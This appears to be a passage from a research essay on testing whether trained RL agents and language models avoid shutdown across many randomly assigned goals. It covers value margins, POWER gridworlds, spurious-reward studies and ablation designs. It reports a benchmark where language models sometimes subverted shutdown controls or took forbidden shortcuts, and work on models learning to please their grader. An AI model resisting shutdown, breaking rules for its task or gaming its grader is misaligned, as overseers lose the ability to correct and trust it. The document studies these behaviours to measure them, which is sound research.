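| Tile 0; each room uniform from −1 to 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Tile and rooms each uniform from 0 to 1 | 67.5% | 7.5% |
| Tile and rooms each uniform from −1 to 1 | 72.5% | 52.5% |
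| A reward of 1 on the tile or in one room, 0 elsewhere | 75% | 75% |

When the tile has a negative reward, a step in a hub with a reward of 0 is better than a step on the tile. This alone can make the detour worthwhile for an agent that gives most weight to the next step, which is why the fourth row stays above one half at γ = 0.1. The value margin accounts for this, but making the hub unattractive in itself requires keeping the other rewards at or above 0.

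For theoretical purposes, Tarsney proposes conditions on "randomly generated" goals so that the draw reflects ignorance of an agent's final goals. The distribution should be symmetric, so that swapping the values of two outcomes doesn't change how likely an assignment is. It should also be regular, giving every region of possible assignments positive probability. Fixing the tile at 0 while the rooms vary breaks both conditions. Placing a single reward of 1 at random satisfies symmetry but not regularity. Giving the tile and all the rooms independent uniform rewards satisfies both.

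A developer worried about its own systems would do better to sample from reward functions its staff might plausibly write than to start from ignorance, even if those functions are neither symmetric nor regular. Because the experimenter assigns the goals, the test can't show which goals an agent would learn from an ambiguous training process. To address that question, Krakovna and Kramar had to assume that agents are equally likely to learn every reward function that fits their training, an assumption that *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) calls Equiprobable Training-Consistent Reward. The goal-randomization test, which is limited to assigned goals, doesn't need this assumption.

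### Rearranging one reward function

An experimenter can take one reward function and permute it over the states instead of drawing new numbers for each goal. For example, the rewards 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0 can be assigned to the tile and three rooms in 24 ways. At γ = 0.9, the tile is the better choice in the six arrangements where its reward is 1, and going round is better in the other 18.

Every permutation contains the same four numbers, which helps control for differences in how hard the goals are to learn. Reward functions with larger or more frequent rewards are often easier to learn from, so in an ordinary random sample the goals that favour the detour may also differ in difficulty. With permutations, the experimenter can match an arrangement that puts the 1 on the tile with the arrangement that swaps it into room A, and compare agents trained on each. If their choice at the fork changes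 with the swap, the cause is either the location of the reward or chance differences between runs.

The swaps have to include the tile, because swapping rewards only among the rooms changes which room is best but not the size of the best room's reward, so the margin stays the same. This example has only four margins, −4.6, 3, 6 and 9, with six arrangements for each. Agents with the same margin should behave alike. If they go round when the best room is A but not when it is C, the experimenter has found a problem with exploration or some feature of the map.

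The share of 18 in 24 also depends on the numbers chosen. Changing 0.6 to 0.95 makes the tile better in six more arrangements, for a split of 12 to 12, because a reward of 1 received one step later is worth only 0.9 at this discount factor. A test on the permutations of a single reward function may not generalise to other sets of rewards, so it is better to permute several.

### Repeating the test at a low discount factor

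If agents take the detour to get later reward, training new agents with a low γ should make it less common. This check depends heavily on the choice of reward distribution. When the rewards for the tile and each room are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the detour is optimal for 3γ/4 of goals, a share that falls from 67.5% at γ = 0.9 to 7.5% at γ = 0.1. If trained agents still took the detour most of the time at γ = 0.1, later reward could not be the reason.

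The check is much weaker when shutdown is worth 0, because the sign of the margin, γb/(1 − γ), then depends only on whether the best room's reward is positive. Lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.1 makes every margin 81 times smaller but reverses none of them, so an optimal agent behaves the same. A learning agent may become less consistent as the margin shrinks, but that prediction is vaguer. At γ = 0, every margin is 0, so the theory makes no prediction.

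Changing γ can also affect how well an algorithm learns. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* reports that PPO and DQN did significantly worse with γ = 1 in MiniGrid, a set of small grid environments, and so uses 0.99 there. A change in the detour rate between two values of γ could come from a difference in how well the agent learned, so the competence check has to be repeated at each value.

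### Gridworld measurements of POWER

The best-known experiments that sample many reward functions come from Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI. He measured POWER, Turner and colleagues' measure of how much an optimal agent can achieve on average across many possible goals, in gridworlds where an agent moves between cells or stays put. For each reward function, he drew every cell's reward independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

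In a three-by-three grid, the centre had more POWER than the corners. A hand calculation confirms this for an agent that cares only about its next step. From a corner it can choose among three cells, counting its own, and the best of three uniform rewards averages 3/4. From the centre it can choose among five, and the best averages 5/6. In a maze, short-sighted agents had the most POWER at junctions, less in corridors and least at dead ends. When Harris raised γ from 0.01 to 0.99, POWER became concentrated in a few central cells, from which an agent could reach the whole maze quickly. The same contrast between local and global position appeared in an irregular grid of 220 cells.

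POWER is concentrated only in relative terms. A theorem by Turner and colleagues implies that, with rewards between 0 and 1, two cells that an agent can step between in either direction differ in POWER by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99. In the small grid, every cell's POWER approaches 9/10 as γ approaches 1, because a patient agent can reach the best of the nine cells from anywhere. Small differences remain visible in Harris's animation because the colours run from the lowest to the highest value in each frame. Irreversible choices can create differences that persist however patient the agent is. In the fork, for example, the hub has POWER 3/4 and the tile 1/2. Shutdown is usually irreversible too.

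Harris later extended the work to pairs of agents and concluded that it gave direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis. That conclusion is too strong if the thesis is about trained agents. He used value iteration to compute the optimal policy for each sampled reward function, so the agents never had to explore and never settled on suboptimal behaviour. The results show which positions are useful in these environments, which helps in designing a test, but they don't show whether a learning algorithm would lead agents to those positions.

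An action that leads to more POWER can still be the worse choice for most reward functions, so POWER also cannot replace the value margin. In Turner and colleagues' example, such an action is optimal for only 1/3 of reward functions.

In a reply to a reader, Harris suggests measuring POWER at each step along an agent's path. He expects it to rise while the agent moves to a good position and to fall once the agent commits to its particular goal. The fork fits this pattern, since an agent going to room B passes through the hub, where POWER is 3/4, and ends in a room where it is 1/2, no higher than on the tile. Repeating the measurement with trained agents would be a useful addition to a goal-randomization test. Harris also notes that it would be easy to add a "death" state that the agent can never leave.

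### Experiments on trained agents

No research paper published by October 2026 appears to report the full test, which would train deep reinforcement learning agents or language models separately on many sampled goals and compare their shutdown avoidance with its value margin. A small experiment in a blog or forum post could have gone unnoticed. But when Clark surveyed the evidence for power-seeking in August 2026, he relied on theorems about optimal policies, Krakovna and Kramar's argument about learned goals, and Harris's gridworlds. He described it as an open question whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as a cost.

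Some studies have trained deep agents on a few hand-picked rewards. *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?* (2023) applied several algorithms to a type of model used to study climate policy, with three reward functions. Under all three, the DQN agents' first 50 actions combined two policies 75% of the time and used one of the two alone 25% of the time. A convergent instrumental step might produce a shared opening like this, but the study was not designed to test for one, and three hand-picked goals are too few to generalise from. The policies also depended heavily on the algorithm, and one algorithm struggled to learn at all.

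*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares PPO agents trained to operate a simulated power grid under different reward functions. The agents kept the grid running for a similar number of time steps under each reward. But the task is to keep the grid running, so people who design rewards for it will naturally favour that. Without goals that reward early failure, nobody can tell whether these agents fit pattern A or pattern B.

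Forty goals with five seeds each require 200 training runs. That takes a modest amount of computing in a gridworld but would be very expensive with a large language model, which may be why researchers who study language models vary the goal in the prompt instead. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven terminal tasks, such as submitting analyses before a virtual machine shuts down. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, and in most conditions the rules forbade the shortcut. In the virtual machine task, the shortcut was to subvert the shutdown controls. Each model attempted eight versions of each task three times, for a total of 1,680 trials.

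The models took the shortcut in 86 trials, or 5.1%. Three tasks accounted for about 73 of these cases, a rate of roughly 10%, while the rate in the other four tasks was little more than 1%. Two Gemini models produced about two thirds of all cases. Each task has its own shortcut, from tampering with a maintenance control to moving credits from another team, so the goal and the behaviour change together. The uneven rates would count against a tendency shared across goals if the goal changed but the shortcut stayed the same.

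The benchmark shares two good features with the test. Programs inspect the computer's state and record separately whether the model completed its task and whether it took the shortcut, which keeps competence distinct from behaviour. The benchmark also has two versions whose rules permit the shortcut, but the shortcut is useful in only one of them. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues can therefore test whether usefulness matters while permission stays the same, much as the value margin does across reward functions. Unlike in the test, though, each model has the same training in every version, including any habits it acquired during that training.

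The language-model study by Alparslan and colleagues varies the stage of training rather than the goal. Its test items present different scenarios to the same model. In early results for a larger model from the same family, the rate of instrumentally convergent reasoning fell from 36% to 22%.

A claim about many goals can also rest on a single training run. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) proposes that reinforcement learning encourages models to work out what their grader will reward, because doing so reliably improves their score under almost any reward function. The researchers look for signs of this during one run, the training of OpenAI's o3 model. An increase during that run would fit their hypothesis, but it could also result from something peculiar to o3's rewards. To distinguish these explanations, they would have to train more models with different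 graders, including some where paying attention to the grader gives no advantage.

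## Why a behaviour can persist across goals for ordinary reasons

Suppose an experimenter trains agents on forty different goals and nearly all the agents go round the tile. The agents share a map, a learning algorithm and perhaps a set of recorded episodes or a pretrained network, and any of these could produce the detour whatever the goal. This is the main way the goal-randomization test can give a false positive. Comparing goals with positive and negative value margins will reveal the false positive, provided the sample contains enough of both. But goals with negative margins may be rare, and for a language model the margin is usually too hard to calculate.

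A more direct check is to train agents on a reward that contains no useful goal and see whether they still take the detour. Researchers have done something similar with simulated robots and language models. They measured how well the robots moved and how well the models solved mathematics problems, so none of the results below is a case of misbehaviour. These results are still relevant to the design of the test because they show how much of an agent's behaviour can survive when the reward is useless.

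### Robots that stayed upright under the wrong reward

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed set of recorded episodes. The agent doesn't act in the environment during training, so it can't find out what follows an action that isn't in the recordings. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested how much such agents depend on their reward. One of their tasks used the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should move forward as fast as possible without falling. They kept the recorded movements but replaced the reward at every step with 0, a random number between 0 and 1, or the true reward multiplied by −1.

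Agents trained on these wrong rewards often did much better than the policy that produced the recordings, and better than agents trained only to imitate it. In some cases they beat agents trained on the true reward. They also kept the hopper upright for longer. The result for the negated reward is the most surprising of the three, because that reward penalises the agent for doing what the task requires.

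Part of the explanation is that offline algorithms are usually pessimistic, which means they give a low value to actions that may lead outside the recordings. The other part is a bias in the recordings. A hopper episode ended when the robot fell, so the long recordings were mostly the good ones. The surest way to remain among recorded states for a long time is therefore to copy the long recordings, in which the robot stayed upright. Li and colleagues call this tendency a "survival instinct", but it keeps the agent within the data, which for the hopper happens to require not falling.

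They illustrate this with a small gridworld in which touching a key gives +1 and touching lava gives −1. Recordings stopped early if the agent touched the lava, and otherwise ran until a time limit. An agent that reached the key could stay there forever. The learning algorithm works much like value iteration, but it starts from pessimistic values and subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times that action was recorded in that state, so an action recorded once gets ten times the penalty of one recorded a hundred times. The algorithm also treats any recording that stops short as having the lowest possible return. All three wrong rewards led to the same policy, which goes to the key. An agent trained by imitation failed because it copied the bad recordings along with the good ones.

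Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximising return under the given reward while staying within the recorded states and actions. If only one kind of behaviour satisfies that constraint, changing the reward will have almost no effect on what the agent does.

The same thing could happen at the fork. Suppose the recordings stop one step after an agent enters the tile, while the recordings of the rooms continue. Let rewards lie between −1 and 1 with γ = 0.9, and let a simple pessimistic algorithm count every unrecorded step as −1. A tile with reward T then has a value of

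T − (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = T − 9,

while going round to a room with reward b has a value of 9b, since the hub gives 0. If the tile pays 1 and the rooms pay 0, the true returns are 10 and 0, but the algorithm compares −8 with 0 and the agent goes round. With independent uniform rewards for the tile and the rooms, the detour is really optimal for 72.5% of reward functions. This algorithm would choose it for all but about 1 in 47,000. An experimenter who looked only at the overall rate would seem to have found a nearly universal instrumental aim, when the real cause was that somebody stopped recording too early. Letting the recordings run on at the tile would remove the effect.

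### Where the effect fails

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms, and the agents' failures support the explanation as much as their successes do. In the half-cheetah task, in which a robot runs, episodes never end early and every recording lasts 1,000 steps. Agents trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better there than the recorded behaviour or plain imitation. Other datasets mixed the behaviour of many policies, so agents could stay within the recordings in several ways, some of them poor. On those datasets, agents trained with wrong rewards generally did worse than agents trained with the true reward.

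The results also depended on the algorithm. One of the five, CQL, failed almost completely with wrong rewards on a simulated two-legged walker. But when the recordings came from an expert walker or half-cheetah, all five reached expert level with wrong rewards, because staying within such recordings amounts to copying the expert.

Before training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed the terminal transitions, the steps where an episode ends in a fall, from the hopper and walker recordings. Algorithms normally count all reward after a terminal step as 0, which is attractive to an agent whose other rewards are negative. In a shutdown experiment, a pessimistic agent's choice to avoid shutdown could therefore depend on whether recorded shutdowns count as 0 or as unknown.

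Agents that learn by acting don't usually have this pessimism, because they can step onto the tile and see what happens. Li and colleagues contrast their results with this kind of online training, which is known to be sensitive to the reward. But they also count penalties for departing from recorded behaviour as a form of pessimism. Many methods for training language models include a similar penalty for departing from the original model, so they might produce a related effect, although these experiments don't test for it.

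Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a routine check on offline algorithms. They also turn the result into a score for the data:

estimated bias = J* / (J* − J_worst)

Here J* is an estimate of the best possible true return, and J_worst is the lowest true return among agents trained on the zero, random and negated rewards. If J* is 100, the score is 10 when J_worst is 90 and 1.25 when J_worst is 20. A high score is a sign that the data alone nearly determine the behaviour, so changing the reward will have little effect.

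### Mathematics learned from coin tosses

Language models show a similar effect. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes several answers to a problem, and a program scores each answer 1 if its final result is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the rewarded answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) instead scored each answer 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. After 300 training steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, had risen 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points when it was trained with correct rewards. Models from two other families, Llama and OLMo2, gained little or nothing from random rewards, and some got worse.

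It is tempting to suppose that random rewards help because most of Qwen's answers are correct, so most of the rewarded ones are too. Shao and colleagues point out that most of the penalised answers would then also be correct. The training algorithm, GRPO, scores each answer against the others for the same problem:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the coin tosses lead to a reward for one answer out of four, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The rewarded answer scores 1.73 and the others score −0.58 each. Over many tosses, every answer's score averages zero, whether the answer is right or wrong.

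Training did change how the model wrote its answers. Before training, 65% of them contained Python code, which the model wrote out but could not run. It got 61% of these right, compared with 28% of the others. Under random rewards, the share with code rose gradually to a peak of 95.6%. Shao and colleagues then made the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." This alone raised its accuracy by 15 points. The same sentence cut the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Random rewards seem to have strengthened Qwen's existing tendency to write code, which happened to improve its accuracy.

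Shao and colleagues trained the model on five rewards, given for correct answers, for agreeing with the model's own most common answer, for putting the answer in a box, for matching a particular wrong answer, and at random. Writing code became more common under all five, at least at first. This closely resembles a false positive in a goal-randomization test, because an observer might conclude that code is useful for all these goals even though the random reward contains no goal. A habit of stepping round things on the floor could spread through a set of agents in the same way.

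### Three explanations and an open dispute

Researchers disagree about why random rewards strengthen existing habits. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can change the probability of each token (a word or part of a word). Once a token's probability has risen by 20%, rewarded answers stop pushing it up, but penalised answers can still push it down. A token that starts at 0.85 can't reach this limit, because its probability would have to be 1.02, so rewarded answers can keep pushing it up. Overall, clipping favours what the model was already likely to write.

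When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain over 650 steps, though these runs were very unstable and some improved by chance. In the first version of the paper (June 2025), they proposed clipping as a hypothesis and left the exact mechanism open. In the February 2026 revision, they present clipping as the explanation and add that such gains do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

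Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment and found nearly the opposite. Accuracy often improved without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They calculate that the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and conclude that clipping is too weak to teach the model anything. The calculation is less convincing than the repeated runs because it compares only sizes. Small pushes in a consistent direction add up over hundreds of steps and can matter more than large random ones, which mostly cancel.

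A second explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems during pretraining. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, against 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems, both rates were 0%. Wu and colleagues then generated fresh arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on these, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and negated rewards quickly ruined its performance.

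*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this account by tracing the gains to particular network layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, the paper treats questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards, which partly assumes what it sets out to explain.

Chen and colleagues propose a third explanation, based on how strong the model already is. They calculate that when c of a model's G answers to a problem are correct, random rewards reduce the training signal for the correct answers by an average of c(G − c)/G. For 16 answers, this loss is 4 when 8 are correct but only about 0.9 when 15 are. This explains why random rewards disturb a strong model less, but doesn't by itself explain why they would help. The formula also gives the same loss for 4 correct answers as for 12. Chen and colleagues partly address this symmetry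 by showing that, in stronger models, less of the loss comes from rewarding wrong answers.

Their experiments are more persuasive. A version of Llama that had learned from a stronger model's reasoning gained from random rewards, while a smaller Qwen-Math model, probably also contaminated, did not gain in the same way. Contamination is therefore not enough to produce the effect. It may still be necessary, because Chen and colleagues say that the models behind this Llama version also show contamination on MATH-500. Wu and colleagues' arithmetic results do not refute the third explanation, although they claim otherwise, because a model can be strong on MATH-500 and weak on long calculations.

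The newest evidence makes this harder to settle. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports training two OLMo-2 checkpoints, with the same architecture and number of parameters, on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. One gained more than the other on average. The number of correct answers rewarded by luck was identical, so it can't explain the difference, and something in the model itself must matter as well. Training on random tokens with no hint of a task brought little improvement.

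*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), an October survey of 58 studies, still lists the mechanism as an open disagreement and notes that the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Which explanation is correct matters less for the design of a goal-randomization test, because under all of them the gain comes from something other than information in the reward.

### Noise is not a sampled goal

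The goal-randomization test and the coin-toss experiment use random rewards in different senses. The goal-randomization test samples a reward function and keeps it fixed throughout training. If room B is assigned a reward of 0.7, the agent gets 0.7 there in every episode, so it can learn that B is worth reaching. The coin-toss experiment uses a noise reward, which is drawn anew each time, independent of what the agent does, so nothing the agent learns about the rooms can help it get more reward. Chen and colleagues define a noise reward for language models as 1 or 0 with equal probability, regardless of the problem or the answer.

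Random rewards can still create an accidental goal if their average is above zero, because longer episodes then collect more reward. Rewards drawn between 0 and 1 average 0.5. If stepping onto the tile ends the episode, it brings 0.5 on average, while going round brings 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 at γ = 0.9, so the detour is worth 4.5 more. Drawing the rewards from between −1 and 1 removes this difference. Li and colleagues' random rewards also lay between 0 and 1, so their zero and negated rewards are cleaner evidence. GRPO avoids this problem by giving one reward per answer and subtracting the group mean.

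Storing the noise creates another risk in offline training, where each recorded step keeps the random number it first received. With few recordings, chance differences between these numbers can act as a weak goal. Redrawing the noise for each training run shows whether the behaviour depends on one particular draw.

### Control arms without an informative reward

These results suggest adding several control arms to a goal-randomization test. A control arm is a group of agents treated the same as the others except for one thing, here the information in the reward. For each arm, the table shows what the experimenter could rule out if the detour stayed common.

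| Control arm | What the experimenter does | What a common detour would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Model before reinforcement learning | Tests the pretrained network at the fork | That reinforcement learning was needed to create the detour |
| Imitation only | Trains an agent to copy the recorded actions | That maximising a reward was needed |
| Zero reward | Trains with 0 at every step | That any difference between rewards was needed |
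| Noise reward | Draws a new reward each time, with an average of 0 | That the reward had to contain information about the rooms or the tile |
| Negated reward | Multiplies every reward by −1 | That the detour had to be useful for the assigned goal, if negation makes its margin negative |

Testing the model before reinforcement learning takes the fewest resources of any arm, but it is easy to do badly. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat format considerably lowers its starting accuracy, so much of its apparent gain from training only restored what it could already do without that format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to Shao and colleagues' work, reports that a prompt unrelated to the task raised accuracy by 19.4 points with no training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat what the original model achieves with ordinary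 good prompting. For shutdown avoidance, this means trying several prompts before concluding that the original model lacked the behaviour. An agent that starts from random weights has no earlier habits, so this arm is informative only for pretrained agents.

Training data can cause a behaviour that an imitating agent doesn't show. In Li and colleagues' gridworld, the imitating agent failed while pessimistic agents trained with zero reward succeeded, although all learned from the same recordings. If the detour is absent after imitation but appears after training with zero reward, the cause is probably how the algorithm uses the data. If both agents show it, the recordings probably contain the detour.

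The zero-reward arm is more informative with some algorithms than with others. A pessimistic offline algorithm still learns a great deal from zero reward, but GRPO learns nothing, because it compares each answer's score with those of its group and makes no update when they are all the same. Shao and colleagues confirmed that GRPO produced no gains when the probability of reward was 0, while probabilities from 0.001 to 0.7 all produced gains. With GRPO, the zero-reward arm therefore only repeats the test of the original model, and the noise arm is needed to isolate the effect of the updates.

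Where an algorithm does learn from zero reward, this arm can be used to estimate a, the general leaning towards the detour in the curve fitted to the results of a goal-randomization test. Every value margin is 0 in this arm, so the detour rate depends only on a. A rate of 88%, for example, corresponds to a = 2. The experimenter can compare this estimate with the value of a estimated from the sampled goals. If they agree, the leaning probably has little to do with the goals.

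The negated reward needs the most care because it is a goal in its own right. Suppose the rooms give rewards of 1, 0.2 and 0 and the tile gives 0.5. At γ = 0.9, the detour's value margin is 4. After negation, the best room gives 0 and the tile gives −0.5, so the margin is 5 and a competent agent should still take the detour. If the rooms instead give 1, 0.6 and 0.3 and the tile gives 0, negation changes the margin from 9 to −2.7. If an agent still takes the detour then, that is evidence against usefulness as the explanation. The experimenter has to choose rewards of this second kind and then check that the agents learned at all, since negated rewards can wreck a model, as they did in Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment.

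Rewarding plausible wrong answers differs from negating the reward. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes training on wrong labels taken from a model's own mistakes. The model earned 149% more reward on average than with correct labels, because it already tended to produce those answers, and training reinforced its errors. A control reward built from an agent's usual behaviour would strengthen that behaviour directly, so the detour's survival would be very weak evidence of instrumental convergence.

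Even a clear result in a control arm does not show that the same cause operates in every arm. Correct rewards also made Qwen write more code at first, but its use of code later declined as it got better at solving problems in ordinary language, a decline that random rewards did not produce. The gain from random rewards was 74% as large as the gain from correct rewards, but the model could be improving on different problems or in different ways. An experimenter should therefore compare the arms on how often the detour occurs throughout training and whether it follows the value margin, as well as whether it occurs at the end.

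The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of experimental arms. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family. They recommend that every such study include random-reward baselines and more than one model family. If a goal-randomization test uses forty goals but only one pretrained network, all forty results may reflect the same behaviour inherited from pretraining.

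## Removing the benefit of the behaviour: environment ablations

If an agent goes round the tile to reach the rooms, it should stop doing so when reaching them no longer has any benefit. An environment ablation tests this by removing one feature of the environment, usually the one that makes the behaviour useful, and keeping everything else the same.

At the fork, the test works better if the tile gives a small reward, because otherwise the two actions have equal value once the rooms are closed. Suppose the tile gives a reward of 0.1 per step, room B gives 1 per step and γ is 0.9. Stepping onto the tile has a return of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 and going round has a return of 9, so the detour's value margin is 8. With the rooms closed, the margin is −1, and an agent that takes the detour for its benefit should switch to the tile.

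### Spoiling the food and giving it away

Psychologists developed this design to test whether an animal acts to bring about an outcome. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, call an action goal-directed only if it responds to changes both in the value of its outcome and in the causal link between the action and that outcome.

Outcome devaluation changes the value of the outcome. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson gave every rat two foods, one that it earned by pressing a lever and one that came whether or not it pressed. They then used illness to put the experimental group off the earned food and the control group off the other. The experimental group pressed less than the control group. Both groups had been ill and had come to dislike a food, so neither illness nor dislike in general explains the difference.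 Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

The rats got no food during the test. As Bouton (2021) explains in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, this means a press never produces a pellet after the pellets have become unpleasant. If it did, ordinary punishment could teach the rat to stop pressing. Balleine and Dezfouli note that heavily practised actions persist after devaluation only in tests without food. When the action delivers the devalued food, animals soon stop, however long they have practised.

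The same problem arises with a model-free agent that has stored a value of 9 for going round and 1 for the tile. The experimenter closes the rooms and starts some episodes in the hub, until the agent has learned that the hub is worth nothing. Its stored value for going round is still 9, because it has not made that choice since. If learning stays on when the agent returns to the fork, each trip might move the stored value a tenth of the way towards 0. After 21 trips it is below 1 and the agent switches to the tile. Averaged over a thousand episodes, its behaviour looks almost the same as that of an agent that worked out the consequences and switched at once. With learning off, the model-free agent keeps going round.

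Contingency degradation changes the causal link. The food stays as attractive as before, but the experimenter also gives it away, so pressing makes less difference. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* uses the standard measure of that difference:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

ΔP is the probability of a reward when the animal acts minus the probability when it doesn't. If a pellet arrives with probability 0.05 in a second with a press and never otherwise, ΔP is 0.05. Giving free pellets with the same probability in seconds without a press lowers ΔP to 0, and an animal that presses to get pellets should stop. But free food also makes the animal less hungry, so it may press less for that reason alone. *Controlling one's world*, an experiment on primates, controls for this with sessions in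 which the free reward is a different juice from the one the animal is working for. The animal drinks just as much, but its action still makes the juice it is working for more likely.

An experimenter can do all of this at the fork. Removing the reward from the rooms is devaluation. Bricking up the rooms lowers the chance of reaching a reward by the detour to 0. Opening a passage from the tile to the rooms instead lets the agent reach room B by either route. Crossing the tile then gives a return of 0.1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.1, against 9 for the detour. This version keeps the total reward almost unchanged, which helps when agents have to learn from it, but the detour's margin is only −0.1, so a competent agent might take either route.

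The passage makes shutdown harmless instead of making activity pointless. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* describes a similar test on people who had learned to respond to signals to avoid electric shocks. The experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the participants, and then tested them without shocks. Someone who responds only to avoid shocks should ignore the signal for the disconnected wrist and keep responding to the signal for the other.

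### A frozen policy and a retrained one

Experimenters can run an ablation in two ways, which answer different questions. In a frozen-policy ablation, they switch off learning in a trained agent and start it in the changed environment. This tests whether the agent tracks the benefit. In a retraining ablation, they train new agents in the changed environment from the start, which tests whether the training pressure towards the behaviour depended on the benefit. (Changing the environment in the middle of an episode is a matter for counterfactual resets.)

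An agent that takes the detour from habit fails the frozen-policy test, because it still takes the detour when the rooms are closed. The habit passes the retraining test, because new agents trained with the rooms closed get 1 from the tile and 0 from the detour, so they learn to take the tile and never form the habit. The rooms explain why training produced the habit, but the trained agent does not take the detour for their sake. An experimenter who ran only the retraining test might wrongly conclude that it does, and one who ran only the frozen-policy test might wrongly conclude that the rooms had nothing to do with the behaviour.

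Continuing to train the old agent gives a less clear result than training a new one from scratch. An agent that takes the detour 999 times in 1,000 rarely samples the tile's reward, so the detour could persist for a long time simply because the agent explores so little.

The frozen-policy test is fair only if the agent can find out that the benefit is gone. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained thirsty rats to perform a sequence of two actions, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. Immediately after a session with the sugar water, half the rats received an injection that made them ill. The other half received it six hours later, which does not spoil the taste. In a test without sugar water the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second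 action less than the others, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, rats that tasted the sugar water again before the test cut back on the first action too. The rats apparently had to experience the sugar water's new value before it affected the first action.

The detour is also an early step, since the agent passes through the hub before it reaches a room. A frozen network without memory can't learn from a visit to the closed rooms, so the bricks have to be visible from the fork. But a network that has never met bricks may not have learned that they close a room. Starting some training episodes in the hub with one or two rooms closed would teach it this. The experimenter should not include episodes that start at the fork with all the rooms closed, because the agent might then learn to step onto the tile whenever it sees three brick walls, which would be another response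 to a cue.

Balleine and Dezfouli warn that researchers usually infer a habit from the absence of an effect. An animal that keeps pressing the lever might instead be confused or forgetful, or might fail to connect what it knows about the food with what it wants. One safeguard is to test separately whether the change registered. In *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, the experimenters let rats eat one food until they were full and ran the lever test. They then offered both foods freely and measured how much the rats ate, to check that the devaluation had worked. A comparable check for the fork is to place the frozen agent in the hub with only one room open. If it walks into the bricks, its persistence at the fork is weak evidence of a habit.

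The amount of training alone does not show whether a behaviour has become a habit. Bouton reports that rats trained to press during a 30-second tone were still sensitive to devaluation after about 1,054 rewarded presses, whereas other procedures can produce a habit after about 360. When every tone brought at least one pellet, the rats did form a habit. Bouton suggests that an animal pays less attention to its behaviour once the reward becomes predictable. Neural networks may not work this way, but the test is still needed even after a long training run.

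### Crossing the benefit with a cue

An agent may respond to both the benefit and a surface cue, such as the green floor that led to the room with the reward. Testing the benefit and the cue separately can miss this. A 2×2 design tests the agent in all four combinations, with the rooms open or closed and the floor green or grey. The table gives invented detour rates for five frozen agents.

| Agent | Open, green | Open, grey | Closed, green | Closed, grey | Interaction (points) |
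|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes for the rooms | 96% | 94% | 8% | 6% | 0 |
| Follows the green floor | 96% | 10% | 94% | 8% | 0 |
| Has a fixed habit | 97% | 95% | 96% | 94% | 0 |
| Needs both | 95% | 12% | 10% | 8% | 81 |
| Needs only one of them | 96% | 93% | 92% | 9% | −80 |

All five look alike in the original environment, with open rooms and a green floor. The interaction measures how much the effect of the benefit depends on the cue:

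I = (open, green − closed, green) − (open, grey − closed, grey)

For the agent that needs either open rooms or a green floor, closing the rooms lowers the rate by 84 points on a grey floor but only 4 on a green one. Testing only on a green floor would therefore make the rooms seem almost irrelevant. For the agent that needs both, the same test would overstate the rooms' effect, because the agent responds strongly to them on a green floor but ignores them on a grey one. It may have learned to recognise a rewarding room by the colour leading up to it.

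Estimating the interaction takes more data than estimating an average effect. With 100 test episodes in each condition and rates near 50%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points for the average effect of closing the rooms and 10 for the interaction. Halving the interaction's standard error takes four times as many episodes. If the experimenter trains new agents in each condition, precision depends on the number of training runs instead of the number of episodes, and each condition needs several runs.

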